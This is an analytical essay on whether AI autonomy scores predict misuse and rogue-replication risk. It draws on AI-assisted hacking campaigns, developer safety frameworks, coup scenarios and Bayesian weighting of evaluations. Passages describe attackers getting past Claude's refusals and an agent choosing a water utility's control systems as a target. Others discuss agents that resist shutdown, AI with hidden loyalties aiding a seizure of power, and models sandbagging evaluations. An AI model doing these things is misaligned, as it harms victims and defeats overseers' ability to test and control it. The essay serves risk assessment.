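*Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* describes how independent security researchers disputed Anthropic's claim that the campaign's level of automation was unprecedented. Even by Anthropic's account, the attackers were a well-funded group that relied mostly on freely available tools. They could presumably have attacked the same 30 organizations by using more people, so the case is good evidence that agents save labor but not that they made the attack possible.

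The breach of Mexican government agencies that began in December 2025 involved much more human direction. The security company Gambit found the attacker's conversations with Claude. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) lists the federal tax authority and the national electoral institute among the victims. The stolen material included documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. The electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that it had been breached.

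According to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government and private citizen records*, Claude generated and executed about 75% of the remote activity. The attackers wrote more than 1,000 prompts, which led to more than 5,000 commands, so a person gave a new instruction about every five commands. If 75% is a fair value for *f*, AI multiplied the attackers' capacity only by four, yet Live Science ranks the breach among the largest ever.

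People also decided which agencies to target and found ways around Claude's refusals, the first time in about 40 minutes. AI informed many of their other decisions. One of OpenAI's models turned data from 305 servers into 2,597 reports, and a Gambit executive told Claims Journal that AI-written reports specified which internal targets to attack next. OpenAI said its tools had refused the attacker's attempts to break its rules. That is hard to reconcile with the reports, unless the requests looked like ordinary document analysis.

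One victim was the water utility serving Monterrey. The attacker had shown no interest in industrial equipment. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that Claude, while mapping the utility's office network, recognized one server as a possible route to the systems that run the water and drainage, and identified it as a valuable target. The attempt to get in failed. A chatbot could have explained what the server was, but only to someone who thought to ask. An agent that explores by itself can therefore increase both the number and the kinds of harm its user attempts. Dragos, which specializes in industrial security, nevertheless sees no attackers at present whose AI can compromise and disrupt infrastructure autonomously.

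In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) disclosed a further set of campaigns, which the company had disrupted since the previous December:

| Attackers | Targets | Work done by agents | Work left to people | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | Over 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe | Phishing, sorting stolen data, rebuilding malware that defenders had detected | Choosing each target, refining the agents' instructions | Mail from at least eight organizations, over 300,000 identity records |
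| Affiliates of the extortion gang ShinyHunters | Software companies and their customers, an airline, an energy company | Nearly everything in one large theft | Setting general goals, demanding payment | Data from about 200 customers of a single software company |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organizations | Searching for software flaws and collecting documents, partly unattended | Building the workflows, directing intrusions | Student data from an education company, access to a retailer's systems |
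| Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies in four days | Testing targets in parallel | Setting the scope for each target | One vendor's AI access keys, but not the unreleased Claude model the attacker wanted |
| One French-speaking hacktivist | 42 organizations, mainly political parties, media and think tanks | Reconnaissance, reviewing code, checking findings | Choosing targets, publishing the data | Access to at least 14 |

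Agents in several of these campaigns worked for hours or days with little supervision, but people still picked the targets, reviewed the results and turned the data into money. Anthropic remarks that "autonomy and harm are separate axes", since a person directed every step of several of the most serious compromises. In the table, for example, the Russian espionage group stole military and diplomatic material with a person choosing each target, while the fast-moving campaign against 30 AI companies failed in its main aim.

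The clearest effect of autonomy was to lower the cost of an attack. If an attacker's time is worth $50 an hour, a 100-hour operation costs $5,000 and would lose money on a victim who could pay only $2,000. At *f* = 0.9, the attacker's time costs $500, so the same victim is worth attacking. The agents cost money too, but some of these attackers ran theirs on access keys stolen from other customers. A rise in *f* may therefore be most dangerous for small organizations that used to be safe because attacking them didn't pay.

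All of these cases were caught, and Anthropic chose its own because they were notable. A careful attacker running an open-weight model on private hardware would not appear in any AI company's records. Anthropic judges that such campaigns would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. This is plausible, especially for the lone hacktivist, but there is no control group to test it against.

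### Why OpenAI's cyber thresholds mention automation

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to stronger safeguards when a model reaches either of two levels of ability in cybersecurity. A model reaches the "High" level if it removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI reasons that automation could increase the volume of existing kinds of attack enough to upset the balance between attackers and defenders. This is the scale effect, in which a rise in *f* lets the same people carry out many more attacks.

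OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems "without human intervention", or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI is concerned that "unilateral actors" could cause a catastrophe. An attack on a power grid or a military network would normally take a team of rare specialists, any of whom might refuse, talk or get caught. With a model that needs no help, one person would be enough. Excluding human help also makes test results clearer, because when an expert helps a model, it is hard to tell whose skill found the flaw.

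On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, was Critical. It had rated all earlier models High or lower. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for its latest models. It attributed the slowdown to Astra and the Hugging Face incident. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, and monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

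By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and an operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says this ability could cause severe harm if malicious people used the model or if the model took unauthorized actions of its own. The same test results bear on both risks, so a high score for this skill should be read as a warning of misuse as well as loss of control.

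The safeguards for the two risks differ more than the evidence does. OpenAI counters malicious users with refusals, filters and limits on who gets the most advanced abilities. In a test of attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. To guard against the model's own actions, OpenAI trains it to stay within its authorized scope and uses monitors that can interrupt it. A perfectly obedient model would need fewer interruptions, but it would be no safer when a criminal gives it instructions.

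### Releasing an agent on purpose

The attackers in these campaigns kept control of their agents, and most had good reason to, since an extortionist has to collect the ransom and a spy wants to read the documents. Someone who only wanted to do damage might release an agent that earns the money it needs to keep running, and then give up control of it. OpenAI's framework puts this in the same category as an agent that escapes by itself, because its definition of autonomous replication covers a model that survives, copies itself and resists shutdown "whether when explicitly instructed, or at its own initiative".

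A deliberate release is misuse if judged by intention, but unlike the cyber campaigns, it requires an agent that can operate without people. When *H* is zero in the scale formula, the number of operations is zero for any *f* below 1. An agent that does 99% of the work multiplies a criminal's output a hundredfold, but if the criminal goes to prison, the agent gets stuck at the next step that needs a person. By the replacement test, self-sustaining operation is therefore part of this threat, as it is of rogue replication, even though a person intended all of the harm.

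Good behavior in safety tests offers little reassurance when a person releases an agent deliberately, because that person supplies the opportunity and the instruction. This is particularly true if the person has the model's weights and can train its refusals away. Failure in a test of self-sustaining operation would be equally reassuring about deliberate release and loss of control, but a pass is more worrying for deliberate release, because fewer obstacles remain.

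The campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in September already included some elements of this kind of misuse. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen AI access. An attacker who targeted AI companies had a system that switched automatically to a victim's keys, and had also automated opening verified accounts, including passing identity checks, which the models tested in RepliBench had failed to do. A Russian espionage group's AI agents kept modifying their malware until security products no longer detected it.

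None of this amounts to a self-sustaining agent. People built each piece and changed it when necessary. An AI company can cancel a stolen key as soon as it notices the theft, but it could not cut off an agent this way if the agent ran an open-weight model on captured machines, as Guan and colleagues' worm did. Nobody has yet shown all the pieces working together for months while people tried to shut them down.

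### Seizing power without accomplices

A coup needs soldiers who will obey, officials who will sign the orders and technicians who will keep the networks running. Any of them can refuse or warn somebody. In 2025, researchers studying AI-enabled coups argued that capable AI workers could remove this check by replacing these people. A head of state, a military commander or an executive at an AI company might then seize power with the help of a handful of people instead of thousands. The researchers worried most about AI systems with a hidden loyalty to one person, and about small groups with exclusive access to the most capable models.

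A version of the scale formula applies here. Suppose a takeover requires the work of 10,000 people, AI does a share *f* of it, and each person still involved has a 3% chance of raising the alarm. At *f* = 0.9 the plot needs 1,000 people, and somebody will almost certainly give it away. At 0.99 it needs 100 people, and the chance that all of them keep quiet is 0.97^100, or about 5%. At 0.999 it needs ten people, and the chance rises to 74%. The 3% is invented, and the calculation assumes that people decide independently, when in fact an officer who sees others obeying is more likely to obey. But the example shows why an AI system that still needs a supervisor for every few tasks would be of limited use to plotters who need secrecy.

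People could do all of this work, as they have in every coup so far, so seizing power does not in itself require AI autonomy. Seizing power without anybody's cooperation very nearly does. This difference matters because a plot that needs thousands of people will often fail, which makes everyone outside it safer.

The plotters need AI with general autonomy across many kinds of work. It doesn't have to be able to sustain its own operation, since the plotters have money and chips and want to stay in charge. They would also need physical force, which for now means human soldiers, unless robots can replace them. A ruler who already commands a loyal army needs AI less than a company executive does.

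Obedience in AI systems is reassuring when the concern is rogue replication, but people plotting a coup need obedient systems. A participant in an online discussion of these coups pointed out that if AI systems took over a country for someone and then handed that person the power, it would be evidence that alignment was working. A model protects the public if it refuses to help with a coup, whoever gives the order, and has no hidden loyalties.

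The same participant argued that attempting such a coup would also make it easier for misaligned AI systems to take power. The plotters have to trust their AI systems to carry out the takeover, and they can't easily use people to keep those systems in check because few people are involved. If that is right, a coup attempt that began as misuse could end in loss of control.

### Sorting threats by pathway

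Public discussion usually divides the dangers of AI by who is to blame. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate*, for instance, separates doomsday scenarios in which AI comes to control people from those in which a rogue state or other bad actors use it. This division helps in choosing safeguards but is of little use for judging how much autonomy matters. The same article reports a warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spend more time on safeguards. Such a swarm would need much the same abilities whether or not a person had launched it.

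The difference between constitutive and contributory autonomy therefore cuts across both labels:

| | Autonomy helps, but people could do its work | Without autonomy, a different and lesser threat |
|---|---|---|
| Someone intends the harm | Advice to a weapons team, cyber campaigns that people direct | Deliberate release of a self-sustaining agent, seizure of power without accomplices |
| Nobody intends the harm | Gradual delegation of decisions to AI | Rogue replication |

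The claim that autonomy is part of what loss of control means, but only contributes to misuse, compares the top left of this table with the bottom right. It is correct about those two pathways but not the other two. In both pathways on the right, the people who could have stopped the harm by withdrawing their help are no longer needed. A cyber campaign can move toward the right side of the table even if its purpose stays the same. In the Russian espionage group, a person still chose every target, but the agents renewed stolen access on a schedule with nobody involved. If such a group also let its agents choose the targets and find their own computing power, arresting its members might no longer end the campaign.

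## Whether autonomy scores predict misuse ability through general capability

An autonomy score could predict how useful a model would be for misuse even if the misuse required no autonomy. The models that can work alone for a day also tend to know the most biology and find the most software flaws, since their developers gave them more data, more computing power and better training. If this tendency is strong enough, evaluators could estimate how much a model would help a bioterrorist by testing how well it fixes bugs. Autonomy is part of rogue replication but only a help to misuse, and this difference would then matter little in practice.

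In 2024 METR hoped to find a single measure that would work for many threats. *METR Updates & Research Directions* (Barnes, 2024) describes a score that would rise as models became more dangerous, and whose absolute value would show when a developer needed protections. The score would cover many kinds of task, so that a model unusually good at just one would not trigger expensive precautions. Barnes felt "pretty fine" about models that could do less than a person can do in a day, because being unable to pursue a goal coherently for that long is "a pretty big hit to any threat model". Barnes thought the same probably held for periods of up to weeks, except for models with an extraordinary narrow ability.

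This argument assumes that nearly every threat needs a model that stays coherent over long periods, but biological misuse by capable people does not. The argument from general capability is harder to answer, because it requires only that autonomy scores correlate with misuse ability.

### A common cause, and what screens it off

A fall in air pressure moves the needle of a barometer and also brings storms. The needle predicts the storm without causing it. General capability could connect autonomy and misuse in the same way:

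autonomy score ← general capability → misuse skill

Suppose that half of 1,000 models are generally strong. Of the strong models, 90% pass an autonomy test and 80% have some skill that a poisoner would want. Of the weak models, 10% pass and 10% have the skill. Within each half, the models that pass are no more likely to have the skill than the models that fail. These invented numbers give the following totals:

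| | Have the misuse skill | Lack it | Share with the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the autonomy test | 365 | 135 | 73% |
| Fail the autonomy test | 85 | 415 | 17% |

A pass on the autonomy test has a likelihood ratio of 3.3, almost the same as the 3.4 for rogue replication in the earlier worked example, even though autonomy contributes nothing to the threat here. So the objection succeeds for high scores, and a correlate can be as alarming as a constitutive part. The objection is much weaker for low scores. A fail has a ratio of 1/4, compared with 1/71 for rogue replication, because 85 of the 450 models with the skill fail the test and can still be dangerous without autonomy. The correlation would have to be close to perfect to match 1/71.

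If an evaluator already knows that a model is one of the strong ones, the autonomy result adds no evidence about its ability to enable misuse, because its chance of having the skill is 80% whether it passes or fails the autonomy test. Philosophers of science say that general capability *screens off* the autonomy score from the skill.

Testing the skill directly is even more useful. If a direct test is right 99% of the time, a model that passes it has at least a 95% chance of having the skill, even if it failed the autonomy test, and a model that fails it has less than a 3% chance, even if it passed the autonomy test. Only a perfect direct test would make the autonomy score uninformative. With a 99% accurate test, the autonomy result still provides 5 or 6 decibans of evidence, but the direct result provides 20 and usually determines the conclusion.

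Rogue replication is different because a test of self-sustaining operation directly tests part of the threat, so its result adds information even when a general capability score is known. The task horizon is less direct evidence, and it would also add little to the result of a good test of self-sustaining operation.

### How strong the correlation is

Factor analysis, the usual way to look for a general capability, checks whether a few hidden quantities could explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied it to 12 benchmarks from the leaderboard of the testing company Artificial Analysis, using 96 configurations of recent models (each is one model at one effort setting). A single factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026)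 reported that one factor accounted for 75% of total variation across 156 models and 10 benchmarks, but its data came from the same company, so this is hardly independent confirmation.

Other data give weaker results. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* attributes about half the variation in its collection of benchmarks to one dimension. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) reviews a 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues in which the largest of three factors explained only 33% of the shared variation, though the three were correlated. The number of factors depends on the choice of tests and on the statistical rule for counting factors. In all of these studies, though, models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others.

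Zhu also ran an approximate test of screening off, hiding the scores on four benchmarks of professional work and tool use, one benchmark at a time, and predicting them from other information. Release date and model size accounted for 46% of the variation. The average of the other 11 scores accounted for 77%, and a fuller description of each model's strengths and weaknesses raised this only to 81%. If misuse skills behaved like professional skills, an evaluator who knew a model's general score would learn little more about its misuse ability from its autonomy score. But the 12 benchmarks don't test knowledge of weapons, and the 11 predictors included the other benchmarks of professional work, which made the prediction easier.

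The best-known figures on dangerous knowledge are now dated. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared models' general capability with their scores on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer. The correlations were high, at 0.875 for biology, 0.811 for chemistry and 0.860 for cybersecurity. WMDP scores correlated about as strongly with the computing power used in training.

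If two scores are connected only through general capability, and the relations are linear, the correlation between them is the product of each score's correlation with general capability. Epoch AI finds that a typical benchmark has a correlation of 0.90 with its general index, partly because the index is built from those benchmarks. If an autonomy score matched that, and general capability has a correlation of 0.875 with hazardous biological knowledge, the autonomy score's correlation with that knowledge would be 0.90 × 0.875, or 0.79. But knowledge doesn't guarantee success in a laboratory. If the correlation between those two were 0.5, which is a guess, the autonomy score's correlation with laboratory success would be 0.39, and it would account for about 16% of the variation. The laboratory trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, in which knowledgeable models helped novices only a little,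 suggests that the relation between knowledge and laboratory success is weak.

### Correlation with the calendar

Much of the agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding. It warns that correlations tend to be higher when tests cover a long span of release dates, as METR's horizons do, running from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any test would rank those two models in the same order, and so would their release dates.

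An autonomy score is a useful proxy for misuse ability only if it also distinguishes models of the same age. Zhu removed the trend with release date from every benchmark, and the main factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. With so few models, the size of the fall is very uncertain, and the 95% interval includes no fall. Zhu also cites Kearns, who removed the effect of model size from an older leaderboard and found that the average correlation between tests dropped from 0.64 to 0.48. A general factor remains after both corrections, but it is probably weaker among models of the same age than the headline figures suggest.

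Time horizons are also too imprecise to rank models released around the same time. METR estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because models tend to fail the same tasks, but METR still sees little reason to care about a 10% or 20% difference between two models' horizons.

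### Horizons in other fields

If one general ability drove performance in every field, time horizons in different fields should at least grow at similar rates. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks and found that they grew at very different rates. Two later studies measured horizons in cybersecurity separately. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures them at an 80% success rate on AISI's own hacking tasks. Lyptus Research tested models against ten professional security experts, as The Decoder reports in *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

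| Field | Time for the horizon to double | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | About 3 months | METR |
| Software | 4.2 months | AISI, from METR's results |
| Cybersecurity | 4.7 months | AISI |
| Cybersecurity | 5.7 months | Lyptus |
| Self-driving cars | About 20 months | METR |

Time horizons in cybersecurity and software have tracked each other closely, which supports using one as a proxy for the other. But METR's own suite includes cybersecurity tasks, so its horizon partly measures hacking directly, and some correlation is to be expected. The horizons also differ in length. Lyptus put Claude Opus 4.6's cybersecurity horizon at roughly three hours at 50% success, a quarter of METR's estimate for the same model on software. Part of that gap may come from Lyptus's limit on how much text a model could process in each attempt.

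Biology has no comparable measurement. METR's nine benchmarks included no test of dangerous biology, though METR listed a test on laboratory protocols among possible later additions. A task horizon might not suit biology anyway, because it relies on longer tasks being harder, and this may be false for a model answering a biologist's questions. On GPQA, a difficult science exam, METR found that the best models did not do much worse on questions that take people longer.

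### Models with uneven skills

After general capability, the next largest pattern in Epoch AI's data separates skill at agentic tasks from skill at vision and advanced mathematics. The pattern is only borderline significant, but it is a problem for the objection, which treats agentic skill as a proxy for all other skills. The five models nearest the agentic end were all versions of Claude, and GPT-5 was among the five nearest the other end. The pattern doesn't determine task horizons, however. GPT-5 had a longer horizon than Claude Opus 4, one of the five most agentic models by this measure, so GPT-5's greater general capability seems to have mattered more.

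Later Claude models have a milder version of this profile. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), they still do better in software than their general scores would predict, but the shortfall in mathematics has shrunk to less than a point on the index for Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

Claude Mythos Preview is a more worrying case. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and puts the model some 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. METR's software results showed little sign of a jump, as the doubling time only fell from 4.2 months to 4 when AISI added Mythos Preview to them. An evaluator who relied on the software trend alone could have missed the largest advance in hacking that year. The comparison is inconclusive because Mythos Preview was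 at the limit of what METR could measure, so a jump in its software skill might not have shown.

Finding software flaws and exploiting them are separate hacking skills. Epoch AI is confident that Mythos Preview was far better than earlier models at exploiting known flaws, but it is not confident that the model was much better at discovering new ones, because companies also spent far more on looking once they had it. The model's reports to the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program, contained one minor flaw and four false alarms.

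Knowledge and sustained action come apart in other models as well:

- Amazon's Nova Premier had better theoretical knowledge of cybersecurity than Nova Pro but did no better in practice hacking exercises, according to *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025).
- GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's short hacking tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on long simulated attacks.
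- SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, examined versions of a model before release and found strong reasoning alongside blind spots on topics that can serve both medicine and weapons. It still thought they might help experts plan something sophisticated.

Autonomy scores are least likely to predict misuse ability in specialized systems. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model can get a low general score while being very capable in its own field. For example, a program that only designs proteins might be useful to a weapons team but would score zero on any test of autonomy.

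### Whether the link will last

Epoch AI describes two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one ability underlies performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer can only improve everything at once. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate but rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Both worlds would produce much the same benchmark scores. Epoch AI takes Claude's uneven profile as slight evidence for the contingent world, and the heavy spending on specialized training data as somewhat better evidence.

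If the link between autonomy and hazardous skill is deep, autonomy would go on predicting that skill whatever developers wanted. If the link is contingent, it would hold only while developers kept paying to develop both. Ordinary customers want help with software and most of biology, but few have a legitimate need for help with the most dangerous parts, and developers have good reasons to leave those out. WMDP was designed partly to help researchers develop *unlearning*, training that removes particular knowledge from a model. If unlearning worked, a model could stop being useful to a weapons team without any loss in its task horizon.

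Safeguards can make a model harder to misuse without changing its abilities. Anthropic's filters for dangerous biology leave the model as good at programming as before, but a novice using the public product gets much less help with a weapon. An autonomy score can't reflect this change, or the opposite one, when someone trains the refusals out of an open-weight model. *Safetywashing* found that resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) had a mildly negative correlation with general capability, between −0.28 and −0.43, in the models it tested. Even a perfect measure of general capability would therefore have been a poor guide to whether a malicious user could get at a model's skills.

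### When to use the proxy

Autonomy is most useful as a proxy when nobody has direct test results. A laboratory trial with novices takes months to organize and run, and developers may have released newer models before anyone publishes the results. Until then, an evaluator who sees a large jump in general autonomy has good reason to suspect that biological skill has jumped too, and to run the direct tests sooner. A broad index of general capability would work at least as well for this purpose, since autonomy predicts biological skill mainly through general capability. For hacking, neither measure is enough by itself. *Domain-specific ECI* notes that Epoch AI's general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks.

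Direct tests can also become too easy. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many tasks in biology benchmarks no longer provide useful information, and that recent gains are mostly on the difficult ones. Cybersecurity tests have the same problem. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that tests meant to last for years "are saturated in months". When every leading model gets nearly full marks on a direct test, the results no longer distinguish between them, and the autonomy score regains some of its value as a predictor of misuse ability.

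Autonomy scores tend to stop being informative at the same time as direct tests of misuse ability, because the same progress saturates both. Mythos Preview, already at the limit of METR's software suite, also completed all six of AISI's longest hacking tasks on every attempt. Writing harder direct tests works better than relying on autonomy scores. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had looked about equally good at hacking, partly because both were near the top of the older benchmarks, until new ones such as ExploitBench showed a wide gap.

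Barnes's case for a general measure is strongest for unforeseen threats, which can't be tested for directly. Many of them would presumably need an agent that can pursue a goal for days and recover when something goes wrong, so a sharp rise in general autonomy is a reason to look for new dangers. But a low score is weak evidence against a threat that might need only knowledge, and in any case the leading models have passed the one-day mark that Barnes proposed.

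Autonomy scores mislead most when people use a low score to rule out misuse risk. Claude Opus 4, for example, was far from worrying by Barnes's standard when Anthropic introduced its protections against biological misuse. The scores also mislead when a developer has deliberately changed one skill or when the model is specialized. In these cases, even a mediocre direct test is probably better evidence about misuse than a more precise measurement of how long the model can work alone.

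## How much weight one autonomy score should carry for each threat

The weight of a test result, the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, is handier here in base-10 units, each worth ten decibans. In the earlier example of 1,000 invented models, the autonomy test has these weights:

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue replication | +0.53 | −1.85 |
| Misuse | +0.28 | −0.26 |

Using a single number for how much autonomy matters discards part of this table and causes large errors. Rogue replication starts at a probability of 10%. An evaluator who uses a weight of 0.53 in both directions lowers it to about 3% after a fail, when the right answer is 0.16%. One who uses 1.85 in both directions raises it to 89% after a pass, when the right answer is 27.5%. Averaging across threats is no better, because the average weight of a fail, about −1.05, puts both threats at 1%, which is six times too high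 for replication and six times too low for misuse.

The evaluator can't choose the two weights for a threat separately either. The probabilities after a pass and after a fail, averaged according to how often each result occurs, must equal the 10% the evaluator started with. For replication, 36% of models pass and end at 27.5%, and 64% fail and end at 0.16%, which averages to 10%. So when nearly all models pass, as the leading ones probably do now, a pass can hardly raise the estimate.

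### Two models with the same average

We now add a direct test of misuse ability. Of the models that make misuse feasible, 90% pass it, as do 20% of the others. We assume that its result is independent of the autonomy result once we know whether misuse is feasible, and that it carries no information about replication. A pass then has a weight of +0.65 for misuse, and a fail has a weight of −0.90. Model X passes only the autonomy test, and model Y only the misuse test.

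| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Log odds of misuse | −0.95 + 0.28 − 0.90 = −1.58 | −0.95 − 0.26 + 0.65 = −0.56 |
| Probability that misuse is feasible | 2.6% | 21.6% |
| Log odds of rogue replication | −0.95 + 0.53 = −0.42 | −0.95 − 1.85 = −2.81 |
| Probability that rogue replication is feasible | 27.5% | 0.16% |

(Some sums differ in the last digit because of rounding.)

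An index that weights the two tests equally ranks X and Y the same, although misuse is eight times as likely to be feasible with Y and replication about 170 times as likely with X. Changing the weights doesn't solve this, because no single ranking can be right for both threats when X is more dangerous for replication and Y is more dangerous for misuse.

For misuse, the direct test changes the estimated risk much more than the autonomy test does. A model that passes the direct test has a 33% chance of making misuse feasible if nobody has tested its autonomy, 49% if it also passes the autonomy test, and 22% if it fails the autonomy test. For a model that fails the direct test, the corresponding figures are 1.4%, 2.6% and 0.8%.

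### When a result is enough to act on

Whether these differences matter depends on what a developer would do about them. Suppose a safeguard costs *C* and would avert a loss *L* if the pathway is feasible. If *p* is the probability that it is feasible, the safeguard's expected benefit is *p* × *L*, so it is worth having when

p > C / L

People may not attempt something even if it is feasible, so *L* has to include the chance of an attempt, the damage it would cause and the share of that damage the safeguard prevents. With a 2% chance of an attempt each year, damage of $100 billion and a safeguard that prevents half of it, *L* is $1 billion a year. If the safeguard costs $50 million a year, it is worth having when *p* is above 5%.

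In this example, which uses invented numbers, each threat has a 10% probability before any test, so the developer should protect against both. If the model fails an autonomy test, the probability of replication falls to 0.16%, and that result alone is enough to drop the protections against it. The probability of misuse falls only to 5.8%, just above the threshold, so the protections against misuse should stay. The decisions for the two threats would differ at any threshold between 0.16% and 5.8%.

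At a 5% threshold, model X needs protection against replication and model Y needs protection against misuse. A developer who relied on the index would treat them alike, and would either add two unnecessary safeguards or omit two necessary ones. Once the direct result is known, the autonomy result does not change the misuse decision, because all four combinations of results fall on the same side of 5% as the direct result alone.

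If the damage is $10 trillion instead of $100 billion, the threshold falls to 0.05%. Even a model that fails the autonomy test then poses too much replication risk to go without a safeguard, and every model in the example needs both safeguards whatever its scores. For harms on that scale, an evaluator needs a far better test or a far cheaper safeguard.

Irreversible harm raises *L* because the loss includes everything people could otherwise have recovered. Uuk and colleagues note that loss of control may be permanent, whereas researchers can improve the evidence about it. They conclude that regulators should keep investing in evaluation without dismissing the risk or raising a short-term alarm. They also warn that the worst incidents may be impossible to detect, trace or recover from, so monitoring a model after release is not enough by itself.

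Some decisions, such as publishing a model's weights, are also irreversible. A company that runs a model on its own computers can repeat the tests when somebody writes a better harness, and add safeguards if the result changes, but it can't do that once the weights are public. For an open-weight release, *p* should therefore be the probability that the pathway becomes feasible at any time while people still use the model, including with tools that don't exist yet.

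### How many capable models a test can miss

The weight of −1.85 assumes that the autonomy test misses only one capable model in a hundred. If it misses one in ten, the chance of replication after a fail is 1.5% (or 1.6% with the total number of passes held fixed, as before), which doesn't change the decision at a threshold of 5%. Stricter thresholds leave much less room:

| Threshold for safeguards | Largest miss rate at which a fail still clears a model for replication | Capable models that would all have to pass to show this |
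|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 8 |
| 1% | 6.5% | 45 |
| 0.5% | 3.2% | 92 |
| 0.05% | 0.3% | 936 |

The last column shows how many independent models known to be capable of rogue replication would all have to pass before an evaluator could be 95% confident that the miss rate is low enough. Nobody has yet shown that rogue replication is feasible with even one model, so evaluators have to judge the miss rate indirectly, for instance by paying a second team to get better performance from a model that failed. Such evidence could make it credible that the rate is below a third, but not that it is below 1 in 300.

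A test can miss an ability because the evaluators didn't get the model's best performance (weak elicitation) or because the model underperformed on purpose (sandbagging). *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* treats sandbagging as its own danger and tests for it separately from self-replication. Most of the models it tested in 2025 raised no warning for deception, but several reasoning models did.

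Sandbagging is a worse problem for an autonomy test than poor elicitation. Poor elicitation affects harmless and dangerous models alike, but a model that would replicate on its own initiative has a reason to fail the test, so the misses may be concentrated among the models that evaluators most need to catch. If capable models sandbagged so often that they failed as much as incapable ones, a fail would carry no weight. A fail should therefore carry less weight for models that often recognize when they are being evaluated.

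The misuse estimate is much less sensitive because a fail was weak evidence to begin with. If the same loss of about a tenth applies to models that make misuse feasible, their pass rate falls from 63% to 57%, and the chance of misuse after a fail rises from 5.8% to 6.6%.

### Counting the same evidence twice

An evaluator can add weights only if the tests are independent given the threat, and tests of autonomy rarely are. Suppose an evaluator has results for general autonomy, task horizon and self-sustaining operation, and gives each pass a weight of +0.53. Adding the weights for three passes puts the chance of rogue replication at 82%. If all three tests measure the same ability, the chance should stay at 27.5%, where it was after one pass.

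Combining three fails is more dangerous, because a model that hides its ability in one test will probably hide it in the others, and a poor harness can spoil all three. Treating the fails as independent would put the chance of replication at about 1 in 3 million, low enough to satisfy any threshold above. The true figure could still be 0.16%, or 1.5% if the tests miss one capable model in ten.

The correct weight for a second test takes the first result as given:

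log [ P(second result | F, first result) / P(second result | not F, first result) ]

where F is again the hypothesis that the pathway is feasible. If a second autonomy test agrees with the first in nine models out of ten, whether or not the pathway is feasible, this comes to zero and the test adds nothing. The direct misuse test in the example escaped the problem by assumption. In practice general capability raises both scores, so the 49% for a model that passes both tests is probably too high.

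Few people have measured these dependencies. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested one method in *Conditional Trees*. They asked experts to build simplified Bayesian networks, which link forecasting questions so that the weight of one answer can depend on the answers to others. Evaluators could do the same with tests, but they would need results from many models on every test.

### How far an autonomy finding would move forecasters

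In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies methods of prediction, brought together 22 people who disagreed on a similar question, whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 (human extinction or a collapse with no recovery). The 11 skeptics were mostly superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, and the 11 worried participants were specialists in AI risk. FRI published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. The typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant 31. The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

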